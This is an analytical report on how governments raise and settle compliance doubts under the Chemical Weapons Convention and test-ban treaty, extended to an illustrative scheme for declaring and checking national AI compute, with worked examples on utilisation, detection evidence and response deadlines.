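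The final text of the test-ban treaty has almost the same wording as Article IX, so it encourages states to consult first without requiring it. In Article IX, that wording led to the argument between Britain and Russia after the Salisbury poisoning, but the test-ban treaty adds two rules that might have prevented it. A state that requests an inspection must report what its consultations produced or explain why it did not consult. The Director-General must also ask the accused state for an explanation as soon as the request arrives.

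This second rule makes consultation part of the inspection timetable. The Director-General has six hours to pass on the request, and the accused state then has 72 hours to explain itself. The Council must vote within 96 hours of receiving the request, so it might have only 18 hours to study the explanation. That is very little time for 51 governments, but the compromise is sensible because the accused state gets a hearing and cannot use it to delay the inspectors.

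Nobody has worked out how the consultations would run in practice. A working group began drafting guidelines and template letters in 2002 and shelved them a year later. Preparations for inspections have gone much further. Kommersant (2026), a Russian newspaper, reported that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were taking part in an inspection exercise in Namibia in November 2026.

### What shared data can and cannot settle

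Another advantage of the test-ban treaty over the chemical and biological treaties is its monitoring stations, which detect shock waves in the ground, oceans and air and sample the air for radioactive material. Every State Party has a right to all the data. According to a US government analysis reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, the treaty's staff may not state any conclusion about compliance. Governments would therefore each judge compliance for themselves, using the same measurements. In the Cuban and Ukrainian cases, they had to rely on documents and testimony supplied by the parties to the dispute.

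In August 1997, nine days before the Cuban meeting opened, seismometers recorded an event near Russia's Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya. American officials said it was consistent with a nuclear test, but Guthrie reported at the time that the data seemed to place it about 100 km out to sea. Seismologists outside government could study the recordings, and they later concluded that it had been an earthquake.

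Shared data helps less with small or hidden explosions. Chalmers and Wingo cite an American scientific assessment that a state could be 90 per cent confident of evading the seismic network only if its test had a yield equivalent to less than 100 tons of conventional explosive. A state might also muffle a larger blast by setting it off in a big underground cavity. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment intended to make such tests easier to detect, prompted by allegations that China is conducting them in secret.

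In a case like that, the accuser would have to rely largely on its own intelligence. Some negotiators wanted to exclude such evidence from inspection requests because only a few rich states can collect it, but the United States insisted on allowing it. The accuser would still have to persuade 30 Council members to approve an inspection based on evidence that most of them could not check.

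## Why do governments settle most doubts informally?

Governments settle many doubts informally because the doubts come from gaps or mistakes in declarations, which a state can correct more easily if nobody has formally accused it of breaking the treaty. Private questions have worked with states willing to correct their records, but have mostly failed with states that deny having a weapons programme. Neither private nor formal questions have publicly settled an accusation that a government used chemical weapons.

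### How Britain asked its questions

The fullest account by a government is the United Kingdom's *Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003), a paper for the first conference that reviewed how the treaty was working. Any State Party can obtain other states' declarations on request. British officials read them alongside published reports and other information, and gave four examples of the problems that such a reading can turn up:

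- A state declares that it once made a certain amount of a chemical agent, but the amount does not match what it says it put into weapons.
- A state declares that it made an agent but does not explain how it destroyed it.
- A state has a well-known programme for protecting its people against chemical weapons, but declares neither the programme nor the laboratory that supports it.
- One state declares that it received chemical weapons from another, but the supplier has not declared sending any.

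Britain had sent written questions to several governments about possible gaps and other concerns. They generally replied in writing, and in most cases officials then met at least once. Some governments invited British officials to visit the facility, and at least one submitted a revised declaration. Britain resolved some of its doubts this way. In other cases it accepted that it could never be completely sure, because accurate information about the past no longer existed. Some exchanges were still going on.

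Suppose Sudria has declared that it made 500 tonnes of mustard agent in the 1950s and loaded 420 tonnes into shells. Norland privately asks about the other 80. Sudria finds a ledger showing that it burned 50 tonnes in 1961 and adds this to its declaration, but the records for the last 30 tonnes are missing. Norland has to decide whether to believe the gap is innocent, and it will probably judge by how willingly Sudria searched. Britain wrote that, in its own cases, a state's openness had sometimes helped to ease British concerns.

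These exchanges were still consultations of the kind that Article IX encourages. But Britain had kept all of them confidential and had never made a formal request, which would have required an answer within ten days. Britain said that if another government refused to cooperate, it might make a more formal bilateral approach or ask through the Executive Council, and might eventually request a challenge inspection. It said it would skip consultation altogether if a concern was serious and urgent enough.

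Britain was describing its own diplomacy, so it had a reason to make the method look good. But it admitted that some doubts remained, and John Bolton had said much the same about American consultations a year earlier, so the account is probably accurate. It is vague, though, because Britain did not name any of the states or say how many it meant by "some" and "several".

### Washington's talks with named states

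The US Senate approved the Convention on condition that the president report every year on other countries' compliance. The US State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024), which covers 2023, sets out a policy close to Britain's. The United States thinks governments should usually try diplomacy first when a declaration or an inspection raises a doubt, though they remain free to request a challenge inspection.

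Unlike Britain, the State Department names the countries. It judged that Myanmar, Iran, Russia and Syria were breaking the Convention, and said it could not certify that China was complying. It pursued Syria mainly through the OPCW, and had held bilateral talks with each of the other four at some point.

| State | Main American concerns | Bilateral talks | Position at the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
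| Myanmar | An undeclared programme and mustard gas factory from the 1980s | From February 2019; none after the coup of February 2021 | Unresolved |
| Iran | Undeclared transfers to Libya, incomplete declarations, work on incapacitating drugs as weapons | 2001 and 2004 | No issue resolved |
| China | Research on toxins and on drugs such as fentanyl | Two meetings reported in November 2023 | China said it does not use fentanyl for law enforcement |
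| Russia | Attacks with nerve agents and tear gas, an undeclared programme | "Numerous exchanges", mostly undated | Russia denied responsibility |

Myanmar should have been one of the easier cases, because the suspected programme was about 30 years old. According to a US statement reproduced in Iran Watch's *Strengthening the CWC and Raising the Cost of Non-Compliance*, American officials made sure both the civilian government and the army knew of their concerns, and offered to help Myanmar put the matter right. The civilian government could have blamed the programme on an earlier regime, but the army probably could not, and it took power two years later. In March 2026, Myanmar told the Executive Council that it was complying with the Convention in letter and spirit and had been submitting its reports since ratifying in 2015 (Myanmar, 2026).

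The Iranian case closely matches Britain's example of a supplier and a recipient whose declarations disagree. In 2011 Libya told the OPCW that it had received chemical weapons from Iran in the 1980s, but Iran had never declared sending them. According to The Algemeiner's *US Ambassador* (2018), the American ambassador, Kenneth Ward, made this accusation publicly in 2018 and cited shells, mortar rounds and bombs of Iranian origin. The last American talks with Iran about compliance took place seven years before Libya's declaration, so it seems that Washington had never raised this mismatch with Iran bilaterally, although it needed no secret intelligence to do so.

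A government that asks informally may get a reply that does not address its doubt, as the United States did from China. American officials had raised the possibility that China was developing fentanyl as an aerosol, partly because scientists at a Chinese military institute had shown interest in military uses of such drugs. China replied with a statement about law enforcement, which did not address that possibility. A formal request under paragraph 2 would have obliged China to do so.

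The American and British records are hard to compare, although the American one looks much worse. The State Department writes at length only about countries it still suspects, so a government that had cleared up a doubt would not appear. Britain was trying to persuade other states to adopt its method.

### Mistakes that the OPCW helps to fix

The Technical Secretariat also avoids accusations when a state's paperwork is late or wrong. Trapp reports that the OPCW treated many such failures as "implementation deficiencies", because calling them non-compliance would have created political animosity. Officials explained what was missing and offered help.

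When many states failed to submit their first declarations in the late 1990s, Secretariat staff visited governments and, where they could, collected the documents on the spot. Experts advised states on whether they had to declare particular facilities, and used open sources to help them find chemical plants they had overlooked. The Secretariat also commented on draft laws and trained officials. Even the United States was late in declaring its chemical industry, because it was late in passing its own law to carry out the Convention.

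This approach has brought slow progress. In 2003 the States Parties gave themselves two years to put the necessary national laws and offices in place. Ten years later, 97 states still had not adopted all the measures they needed. By July 2023, according to the U.S. State Department, 68 had not reported laws covering all the initial measures. The two counts may not be directly comparable, but they suggest that patience produced results.

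Patience can also leave a state unverified for years. Tonga's first declaration, due in July 2003, had still not arrived at the end of 2023, so the Secretariat could not carry out its verification tasks there. Few governments can seriously suspect Tonga of hiding nerve gas, and threatening it with suspension would be absurd. But if nobody objects when a declaration is missing for 20 years, a state with something to hide can also claim that its own declaration is just late.

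The OPCW does put some pressure on these states by publishing which ones are behind. Its yearly report on national laws has a table covering each state, and *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) covers submissions up to 31 March 2026. A government can therefore face public pressure to submit a declaration without being accused of leaving anything out of it.

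### A missed deadline that nobody punished

The States Parties took a similar approach to a far more serious failure. The Convention gave states ten years to destroy their chemical weapons and let the Conference add up to five more, so the last possible date was 29 April 2012. The two largest possessors, Russia and the United States, were going to miss it. The international lawyer Masahiko Asada treats the Conference's December 2011 decision as an example of an informal procedure for dealing with non-compliance.

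The word "informal" can mislead here, because the decision was a public document that a treaty body had adopted after long negotiations. It was informal in the sense that the Conference managed a breach without formally declaring one or using its powers to punish. The decision worked as follows, by Trapp's account:

- The Executive Council would meet immediately after the deadline to assess the situation, and the Director-General would report if a state had not finished.
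- Each state that was late had to set a timetable for finishing as early as possible.
- Destruction would continue under OPCW verification, and the states concerned would report regularly on their progress.
- Council representatives would visit to check on the destruction programmes, and the Conference would review the situation.

The States Parties could instead have amended the treaty to move the deadline. Trapp argues that an amendment would have made the delay look normal, whereas the decision kept the obligation in place and let the Council press for a return to compliance. Some also raised the idea of using Article XII but immediately dropped it as unwise and counterproductive.

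Russia finished destroying its main declared stockpile in September 2017, and the United States finished in July 2023, more than 11 years late. The decision therefore got the result that mattered most, but the case was unusually favourable. Both governments admitted that they would be late and wanted to destroy the weapons, inspectors could watch them do it, and the Conference had no disputed facts to establish. Both states were also too powerful for the others to punish easily. A smaller state with the same problem might have met less patience.

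### Saving face and saving time

The best-supported explanation for the informal approach is that it lets the government being questioned save face. A state that receives a private letter can call an omission a clerical error and amend its declaration, whereas a correction made in response to a formal request looks like an admission of wrongdoing. The British cases and the OPCW's choice of words fit this explanation, as does the 2011 decision, in which states almost entirely avoided the word "compliance".

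Saving face helps only if the government has something it can admit without serious consequences. Syria's former government amended its declaration 20 times during talks held outside Article IX, and still hid large parts of its programme. The United States gave private talks with Myanmar little chance to work, because it publicly declared the country in breach the same year it began them.

A more mundane reason is that governments must answer formal requests within ten days. This deadline is the only difference Britain mentioned between its letters and formal requests. States have to declare the chemical weapons they have made or transferred since 1946, and an official may need months to search old military archives for a missing ledger. A government that receives a formal request about the ledger must then send an incomplete answer or break the treaty by answering late, so the deadline probably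 makes a good answer less likely.

### Do counter-requests and secrets explain the reluctance?

Governments might also avoid formal requests because the other side can send questions back, as Russia did in 2021 and 2023. But Britain was already working informally by 2003, so these exchanges cannot be why the practice began. Other governments had asked Britain about the conversion and destruction of its former weapons factories, and Britain said it welcomed the questions. A state that can answer such questions has little reason to fear a counter-request. The recent counter-requests all came from Russia, so they may show only that questioning Russia leads to counter-requests.

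Protecting intelligence is an even weaker reason to prefer a private letter. A spy agency mostly needs to hide its sources from the government it is spying on, and that government reads the letter whether it is private or public. If Norland asks about a particular shed, Sudria learns what Norland has seen. Confidentiality keeps the information from other states, which may matter if Norland got it from an ally. But a formal request under paragraph 2 can be just as private, and it does not have to include evidence.

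Secrecy better explains why governments sometimes make accusations without presenting evidence. Arms Control Today's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon* reports that in January 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, over the alleged use of chemical weapons, but published no evidence. A government that wants to withhold its evidence may well prefer sanctions, because it can impose them without convincing other states.

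Governments do not always question each other, even when the evidence is public. In September 2023, hackers opposed to the Iranian government posted what they said were confidential documents from an Iranian military university. According to the U.S. State Department, the documents described grenades that would spread medetomidine, an anaesthetic, and the testing of prototypes. Anybody could read them, so asking about them would not have exposed an American source. But the United States held no bilateral talks with Iran about the Convention that year, and no formal request about the grenades is publicly known.

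### The risk of failing in public, and the Council's votes

Some governments fear that if a formal procedure fails in public, it will be harder to use again. Trapp thinks this fear, together with the political risk, kept states from using the Convention's formal investigations (challenge inspections and investigations of alleged attacks) in Syria. The European Union's *Challenge Inspections* (2003) acknowledged that many had seen challenge inspections as sensitive since the negotiations.

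The fear applies less to letters than to inspections, because an inspection that finds nothing does much more damage than a poor reply. A government that gets a poor reply loses little and can cite it in its next speech. Russia's answer to the 45 states in 2021 left them thoroughly dissatisfied, but Western governments sent Russia formal questions again in 2023 and 2026.

The makeup of the Executive Council explains why a state might avoid asking through it. One observer described the Council's early habit of putting off contested decisions as a "culture of deferral", and the five states that asked in 2026 about Navalny's death were far short of the 28 votes they would have needed to get more than an exchange of letters. But a formal bilateral request needs no votes, so the Council's divisions cannot explain why Britain also avoided sending one.

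### Other ways to apply pressure

When governments believe that a state has used chemical weapons, they often turn to measures that need neither an answer from that state nor a vote. In April 2025, the United States determined that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024. Bruce (2025) announced in *Imposing Measures On Sudan For Its Use Of Chemical Weapons* that American sanctions, including limits on exports and government credit, would follow a 15-day notice period to Congress. Further sanctions took effect in July 2026.

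Under American law, the sanctions on Russia for its chemical attacks stay in place until Russia stops using chemical weapons, gives reliable assurances about the future, and is willing to allow inspections on its territory. The United States has therefore demanded inspections through its own sanctions, without ever requesting a challenge inspection. Russia had met none of the conditions by the end of 2023.

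A group of states can also get the Conference to clarify a rule for everyone. In 2021 the United States, worried about Iranian work on drugs that act on the central nervous system, led a successful effort to have the Conference declare that police may not use such drugs as aerosols. China, Iran, Russia and Syria opposed the decision. The decision weakened a legal excuse that several governments might have used, although it could not show what Iranian laboratories were doing. In November 2023 the Conference also recommended collective measures for the first time, including steps to keep certain chemicals and equipment from reaching Syria.

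A country that has suffered an attack can also use a technical assistance visit, which produces better evidence than an exchange of letters. Like sanctions, these visits help to explain why states have sent so few formal questions about poisonings and battlefield gas. They have almost nothing to do with Britain's discreet letters about old stockpiles.

### What other governments never learn

Informality has a serious drawback, because governments outside the exchange learn little from it. If Sudria privately explains to Norland what happened to 30 tonnes of mustard agent, a third state with the same doubt has to ask separately, and Sudria could give it a different answer. A revised declaration partly solves this problem, since every State Party can request it. But an explanation that leads to no revision may be recorded only in the two foreign ministries' files.

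The informal system also favours states with large intelligence services. The U.S. State Department (2025) says its findings rest on facts from the intelligence agencies and on exchanges with other countries. Most governments have nothing comparable. A small state could still notice that two declarations of the same shipment don't match, since that takes only time and someone who can read the languages. It is much less likely to notice an undeclared laboratory, and it may never hear that a larger state has found one.

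A formal request would not necessarily solve these problems, because the two governments can keep it private unless it goes through the Council. The better argument for a formal request is that the other state must give a sufficient answer within a fixed time, so silence is a clear breach. In the paper describing its private letters, Britain also urged all States Parties to make full use of Article IX, so it seems to have seen no contradiction between the informal and formal approaches.

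Secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing how often informal questions succeed. The OPCW publishes no list of them, and Britain's paper is more than 20 years old. States may also have exchanged formal requests under paragraph 2 that neither side ever mentioned. Governments probably settle most doubts informally, but this is impossible to prove. They could fill part of this gap with little effort by telling the Secretariat each year how many questions they had asked and how many they considered closed, without naming anyone.

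The public record also makes formal requests look worse than they are, because the well-known ones since 2018 all arose from alleged attacks, where the accused government had the strongest reasons to deny everything. Nobody has publicly tried a formal request on an ordinary gap in a declaration. It might work well there, perhaps faster than a private letter, or it might make a helpful official defensive.

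### Why accusations of use are harder

A government can correct a declaration without admitting a crime, but it can hardly admit to part of a chemical attack. This difference probably matters more than whether the question is formal or informal. In 2023, Russia answered a formal question about tear gas in Ukraine with a denial. The U.S. State Department confirms that Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States asked the question under paragraph 2. They wanted Russia to explain an interview on its state television in which a soldier described using tear gas to smoke out Ukrainian troops. Russia called its forces' statements a "misunderstanding". Asking about specific, public evidence got the seven states no further than a broad question might have.

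Public accusation has no better record. On the first morning of the 2003 review conference, the United States accused Iran of breaking the Convention and also raised concerns about Sudan, according to *Where to From Here*, an assessment of the conference. Britain presented its paper on quiet consultation at the same conference. American and Iranian officials met privately again the following year despite the accusation, but those talks resolved nothing either.

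Sudan's government has since tried to answer the American charges with its own inquiry. In May 2025, al-Burhan promised that a national committee would investigate and report immediately. The United States (2025) told the Executive Council that July that it welcomed the committee. An interim report reached the Council in July 2026, 14 months after al-Burhan's promise. The committee had found no evidence of chemical weapons in the places it examined, according to *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026). The American ambassador, Nicole Shampaine, replied that "domestic bureaucratic mechanisms" could not replace independent verification, and called on Sudan to let the Secretariat in.

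Later that month, Sudan said that it had offered to let American experts investigate on site and that Washington had ignored the offer, as Sudan Tribune's *Sudan says U.S. ignored offer to verify chemical weapons allegations* (2026) reports. Similar visits by mutual consent had helped Britain with some of its doubts. If Sudan's account is right, the United States had reasons for caution, because the alleged attacks were by then about two years old and the Sudanese army could have controlled what the visitors saw. But it could have tested the offer by asking to bring OPCW experts and naming the places it wanted to see, such as the sites near the al-Jaili oil refinery where a chlorine barrel was reportedly recovered. Sudan would then have had to open those sites or explain its refusal.

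## What would count as an anomaly in declared AI compute?

An anomaly would be a mismatch, too large to be measurement error, between what a state declares about its AI compute and what independent evidence shows. No state appears to have a treaty duty to make such declarations today, so the scheme described here is illustrative and draws on published proposals. Inspectors could count AI chips more easily than chemicals, but would find it much harder to establish afterwards what the chips had been used for.

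### Chips, operations and utilisation

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Developers train it by adjusting those numbers, and both training and running a model consist mostly of multiplications and additions. Each multiplication or addition is an operation, and compute is the number of operations a job takes. Most of the work happens on accelerators, chips specialised for this kind of arithmetic. Nvidia's widely used H100 can perform up to about 10¹⁵ (a million billion) operations a second.

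AI regulation proposals refer to both total operations and operations per second, which are easy to confuse. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that the total measures how much calculation went into a model, while the rate measures how fast a machine can work.

Accelerators rarely work at peak speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The share of peak speed that they achieve is called utilisation. The total for a site is therefore:

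operations = number of accelerators × peak speed × utilisation × time

An outsider can look up an accelerator's peak speed and may be able to estimate the number of accelerators. Utilisation is harder to estimate because it depends on the software and the type of work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes 50% utilisation for training as "realistic but optimistic".

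### Who has proposed declarations?

No international agreement appears to require states to declare AI compute. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for an agreement like theirs did not exist. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace of AI. The United States and China have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it would not require either country to declare its chips.

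The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, comes closest to the chemical weapons model. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans. States would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, giving its location and the type, number and serial numbers of its chips, and update the register at least every 90 days. They would report any training run above 10²² operations before it started, with an estimate of the total operations. Inspectors could monitor the registered sites continuously, and could visit suspected undeclared sites if the treaty's council agreed.

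The draft also borrows a duty to explain from Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state could ask another state about an ambiguous situation or a possible violation, and the other state would have to provide clarification within five days. But the draft does not define how large a discrepancy must be to justify a request.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes declarations by companies instead of states. Each company would log all its compute in chip-hours and publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, of how much went to serving customers, to research and to other uses. An outside auditor would check the summary, which would also list discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and give an estimated error rate. The summary would be close to a regular report on anomalies, although it would create no duty between governments.

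Other work concentrates on checking declarations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, separates checking declared uses of compute from making sure there are no undeclared ones. An undeclared use could happen at a known data centre or a hidden one. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry of chips.

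The laboratories' proposals of late 2026 are about limiting the pace of AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this as a set of limits that each laboratory would adopt individually. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Such schemes might require companies to disclose compute, but neither is a system of declarations between states.

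Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, who considers loss a better measure than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. This is a good reason not to treat a compute total as a measure of a model's capability, but it matters less for clarification, where the first question is whether a declaration is true. A government can also estimate another state's compute from outside, whereas it would need access to the model to measure its loss.

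### A site with 100,000 accelerators

An agreement could require each state to declare, for every large site and every month, the number of accelerators and the total operations they performed. Other states could use independent evidence to estimate a range of plausible totals, allowing for the error in each measurement. A declared total outside that range would be an anomaly. So would an accelerator count that the evidence contradicts, or a large site missing from the declaration.

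In an invented example, Sudria declares that a site has 100,000 accelerators, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that the site performed 6 × 10²⁵ operations over 30 days. Norland's evidence supports the chip count and suggests that the site was busy all month. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so at peak speed the site could have performed 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Utilisation | Operations in 30 days |
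|---|---|
| 23% (implied by Sudria's declaration) | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| 30% | 7.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 50% | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 100% (physical limit) | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |

If the agreement treats 30 to 50% utilisation as normal for this kind of site, Sudria has declared at least 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations too few, and perhaps 7 × 10²⁵. Even a fairly large error in the chip count would not remove the discrepancy, which disappears only if the site has fewer than about 77,000 accelerators. The result is much more sensitive to the assumed utilisation. If the agreed range started at 20%, the site could have performed as few as 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and there would be no anomaly.

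States would therefore have to agree on the range in advance, probably with different figures for different types of work. A site that mainly answers users' questions can have much lower utilisation than one that trains models, because its chips often wait for data from memory. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation for a given workload as an open research challenge, so nobody can yet set these ranges with much confidence.

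The formula is also better at detecting overstated declarations than understated ones. Sudria cannot have performed more than 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so a higher figure would have to be wrong unless it used a different counting rule. A lower figure could be true, since chips can stand idle. A state that wanted to hide a training run would declare too little, so Norland needs evidence that the chips were working as well as evidence that they exist.

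Sudria's site could have trained a leading model with the operations missing from its declaration. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the missing operations would be enough for at least four such runs. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many took far fewer (reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

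### Innocent explanations, and how to test them

Several ordinary explanations could account for the whole discrepancy. The figures in this table assume that the site otherwise ran at 30% utilisation.

| Explanation | What would have to be true | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Idle or broken accelerators | About 23,000 were out of use all month | Job logs, repair records, power readings for each row of servers |
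| Different counting rules | Sudria left out about a quarter of the operations | The counting method, training code, a repeat of a sample job |
| Different reporting periods | The total covers about 23 of the 30 days | Dated job logs, delivery and installation records |

Idle chips are common. Dean and Larsen count spare chips, downtime and newly installed racks as idle, and in their example of a company's disclosure these make up 7% of the company's compute. If 7% of Sudria's chips had been idle, the expected minimum would fall only to 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so Sudria would need to explain why its idle share was about three times as high. Broken chips could cause a mismatch even with honest records. To stop states from hiding good chips by calling them broken, Scher and colleagues would count a broken chip as working until officials certify its destruction. The register would therefore overstate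 the computing capacity of a site with broken chips.

Counting rules could cause surprisingly large errors. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results during training and calculating them again later, which can add about a third to the work. If Sudria counted only the operations that the model required, it could honestly declare 6 × 10²⁵ when its chips had performed 8 × 10²⁵, which is within the expected range. Number formats matter too, because an H100 works about twice as fast with eight-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so two governments' counts for the same job could differ by a factor of two. The draft treaty deals with this by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

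A difference in reporting periods should be the easiest explanation to check. If most of the accelerators came into use a week into the month, delivery records and the first job log entries would show it. An agreement with a chip register updated every 90 days and monthly totals would regularly produce such mismatches, because a site can change a lot between updates.

States would avoid some of these misunderstandings if they declared chip-hours as well as operations. Sudria, whose 100,000 accelerators had 72 million chip-hours available in the month, would have to assign each hour to a use or list it as idle. Norland could then question the 17 million hours listed as idle instead of arguing about a percentage. However, chip-hours do not show how many operations the chips performed, so a limit on training would still need a count of operations.

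Even good accounts would leave some uncertainty. Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could bring the error in a company's figures down to about 6%, even if the company had strong reasons to cheat. At Sudria's site, that would be between 4.7 × 10²⁴ and 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, more than it took to train DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by two-thirds each year, so an error that could hide only a minor model today might hide a much better one in two years.

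### What could raise the question?

Power use is the most direct outside evidence that chips are working. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, before cooling and other equipment. If 23,000 were switched off, demand would drop by up to 16 megawatts, which a meter at the site should show clearly. The meter would be much less useful for telling whether all the chips were running at 23% or 40% utilisation, because a chip that is waiting for data still draws power. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) warn in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that estimating operations from energy use is imprecise and may reveal only large violations. A state could also hide the demand by putting a data centre inside a power station.

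Records of chip sales can show that a state has more accelerators than it has declared. Scher and colleagues would collect several years of these records from chip makers, distributors and companies that assemble servers. The records name the buyer, but the chips may since have been resold, moved or smuggled. Scher and colleagues also think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. That is enough for one to ten sites like Sudria's, so sales records alone could not show whether such a site existed.

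Satellite images are best for finding large sites. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100s usually has a big building, an electrical substation and a visible heat signature. Images are less useful for sites with around 1,000. Wasil and colleagues note that a state could build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water. Even a clear image does not show how many accelerators are inside, and an operator could replace old chips with ones twice as fast without changing how the building looks from above.

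Inspection records would give the best count, because inspectors can check serial numbers against the register. But an inspector who counts 100,000 chips on 1 March cannot tell how many were there on 20 March, unless inspectors leave seals or cameras behind. To check what the chips were doing, inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared jobs and compare the results. Matching results would confirm that Sudria had described those jobs correctly, but not that it had declared every job. Baker and colleagues would therefore also compare the total for the declared jobs with power readings from the site. These methods would also have to protect company and military secrets.

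None of this evidence alone establishes that Sudria's total is false. A clarification request needs much less evidence, since Article IX lets a state ask about a matter that is merely ambiguous. If sales records supported the chip count and power readings suggested that few chips were idle, Norland could reasonably request clarification. It should be more hesitant if it had only a satellite image and an assumed utilisation rate, because an ordinary explanation would then be quite likely.

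### Is compute easier to check than chemicals?

Accelerators are easier to count than chemicals because they come in whole units, can have serial numbers, and are hard to make in secret. Scher and colleagues report that one company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and that only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Phosphorus compounds, by contrast, have many ordinary uses and suppliers, and one batch looks much like another. A state would also need thousands of accelerators to train a leading model, while an assassination takes very little poison.

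Once chips have been installed, discrepancies are harder to investigate than they are with chemicals. If Sudria buys enough phosphorus for 80 tonnes of pesticide and declares only 25, the remaining phosphorus must be in a product, in storage or in waste, and inspectors can look for it. Unused computing operations leave no such remainder, and an accelerator that trained a forbidden model last month is physically no different from one that was used to answer customers' questions. Inspectors of a data centre would therefore depend almost entirely on records.

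Compute is also easier to move and relabel than a chemical production line, which takes trucks and time to move. A company can send a job to rented chips in another country within minutes, and Norland would then see activity fall at one site without knowing where the work had gone. An operator could log a training run as work for customers, since both use the same chips. Dean and Larsen deal with part of this problem by asking companies to mark customer work whose results they later use to train models.

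Nuclear inspectors have long worked with similar accounts, in which states declare how much nuclear material they hold and where, and inspectors measure it. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found that an early system built around declared nuclear sites repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Syria's hidden munitions exposed the same weakness in chemical inspections. Even a perfect account of Sudria's declared site would not reveal a second site that Norland had never noticed, so governments would still need sales records, satellites and informants.

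Sales contracts and electricity bills may survive for years, but operators may routinely delete the most useful records, such as detailed job logs, temperature readings and intermediate copies of a model, to save space. Sudria's site could pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than ten hours, so one missing day of logs could conceal a banned training run. An agreement would therefore have to require operators to keep these records from the start, because a request to preserve them might arrive after they had been deleted.

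## What deadlines and steps would suit anomalies in AI compute?

About three days would be a reasonable deadline for a first answer about a site as large as Sudria's. The operator should keep its records from the first query onwards, and slow the disputed work if its answer does not settle the matter. No government has agreed to anything like this. The training limit, deadlines and steps below are illustrative and combine Article IX, the OPCW's method in Syria and published AI proposals.

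### What a site could do during the wait

Sudria's hypothetical site of 100,000 accelerators performs about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day at 40% utilisation. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and Sudria is using the whole site for a banned run.

| Waiting time | Existing rule with this time limit | Operations performed | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | Direct question under the test-ban treaty | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 7% |
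| 10 days | Direct question under Article IX | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 35% |
| 12 days | Exchange through the OPCW's Executive Council | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 41% |
| 60 days | Wait before seeking a special session of the OPCW's Conference | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 207% |

The site would reach the limit in 29 days, so the 60-day wait would end a month after the banned run had passed it. Governments could avoid this by first deciding how much compute they are willing to risk, and then working out the deadline:

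deadline in days = operations governments are willing to risk ÷ operations the site can perform in a day

If governments will risk a tenth of the limit, or 10²⁵ operations, the deadline is 2.9 days. How much to risk is a political choice. A government willing to risk half the limit could wait two weeks, so it would have no reason to shorten Article IX's ten days. The deadline also depends on the assumed utilisation, and for a tenth of the limit it would be 3.9 days at 30% and 2.3 days at 50%.

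This calculation uses the whole site's capacity, although only part of its work is in doubt. At 40% utilisation the site would have performed about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations in the month, and Sudria declared 6 × 10²⁵. That leaves 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations unexplained, or 1.5 × 10²⁴ a day, and at that rate the site would take almost a week to use a tenth of the limit. But once Sudria knows that somebody has noticed, it could move every chip to the hidden run, so the whole site's capacity is the safer basis.

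### Why a fixed number of days goes out of date

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause between two AI powers, Gan (2026) assumes that installed compute doubles every six months. If Sudria's site grew that fast, the three-day deadline would have to shrink to 17 hours after one year and about four hours after two. After one year, the site could use more than the entire limit during a ten-day wait.

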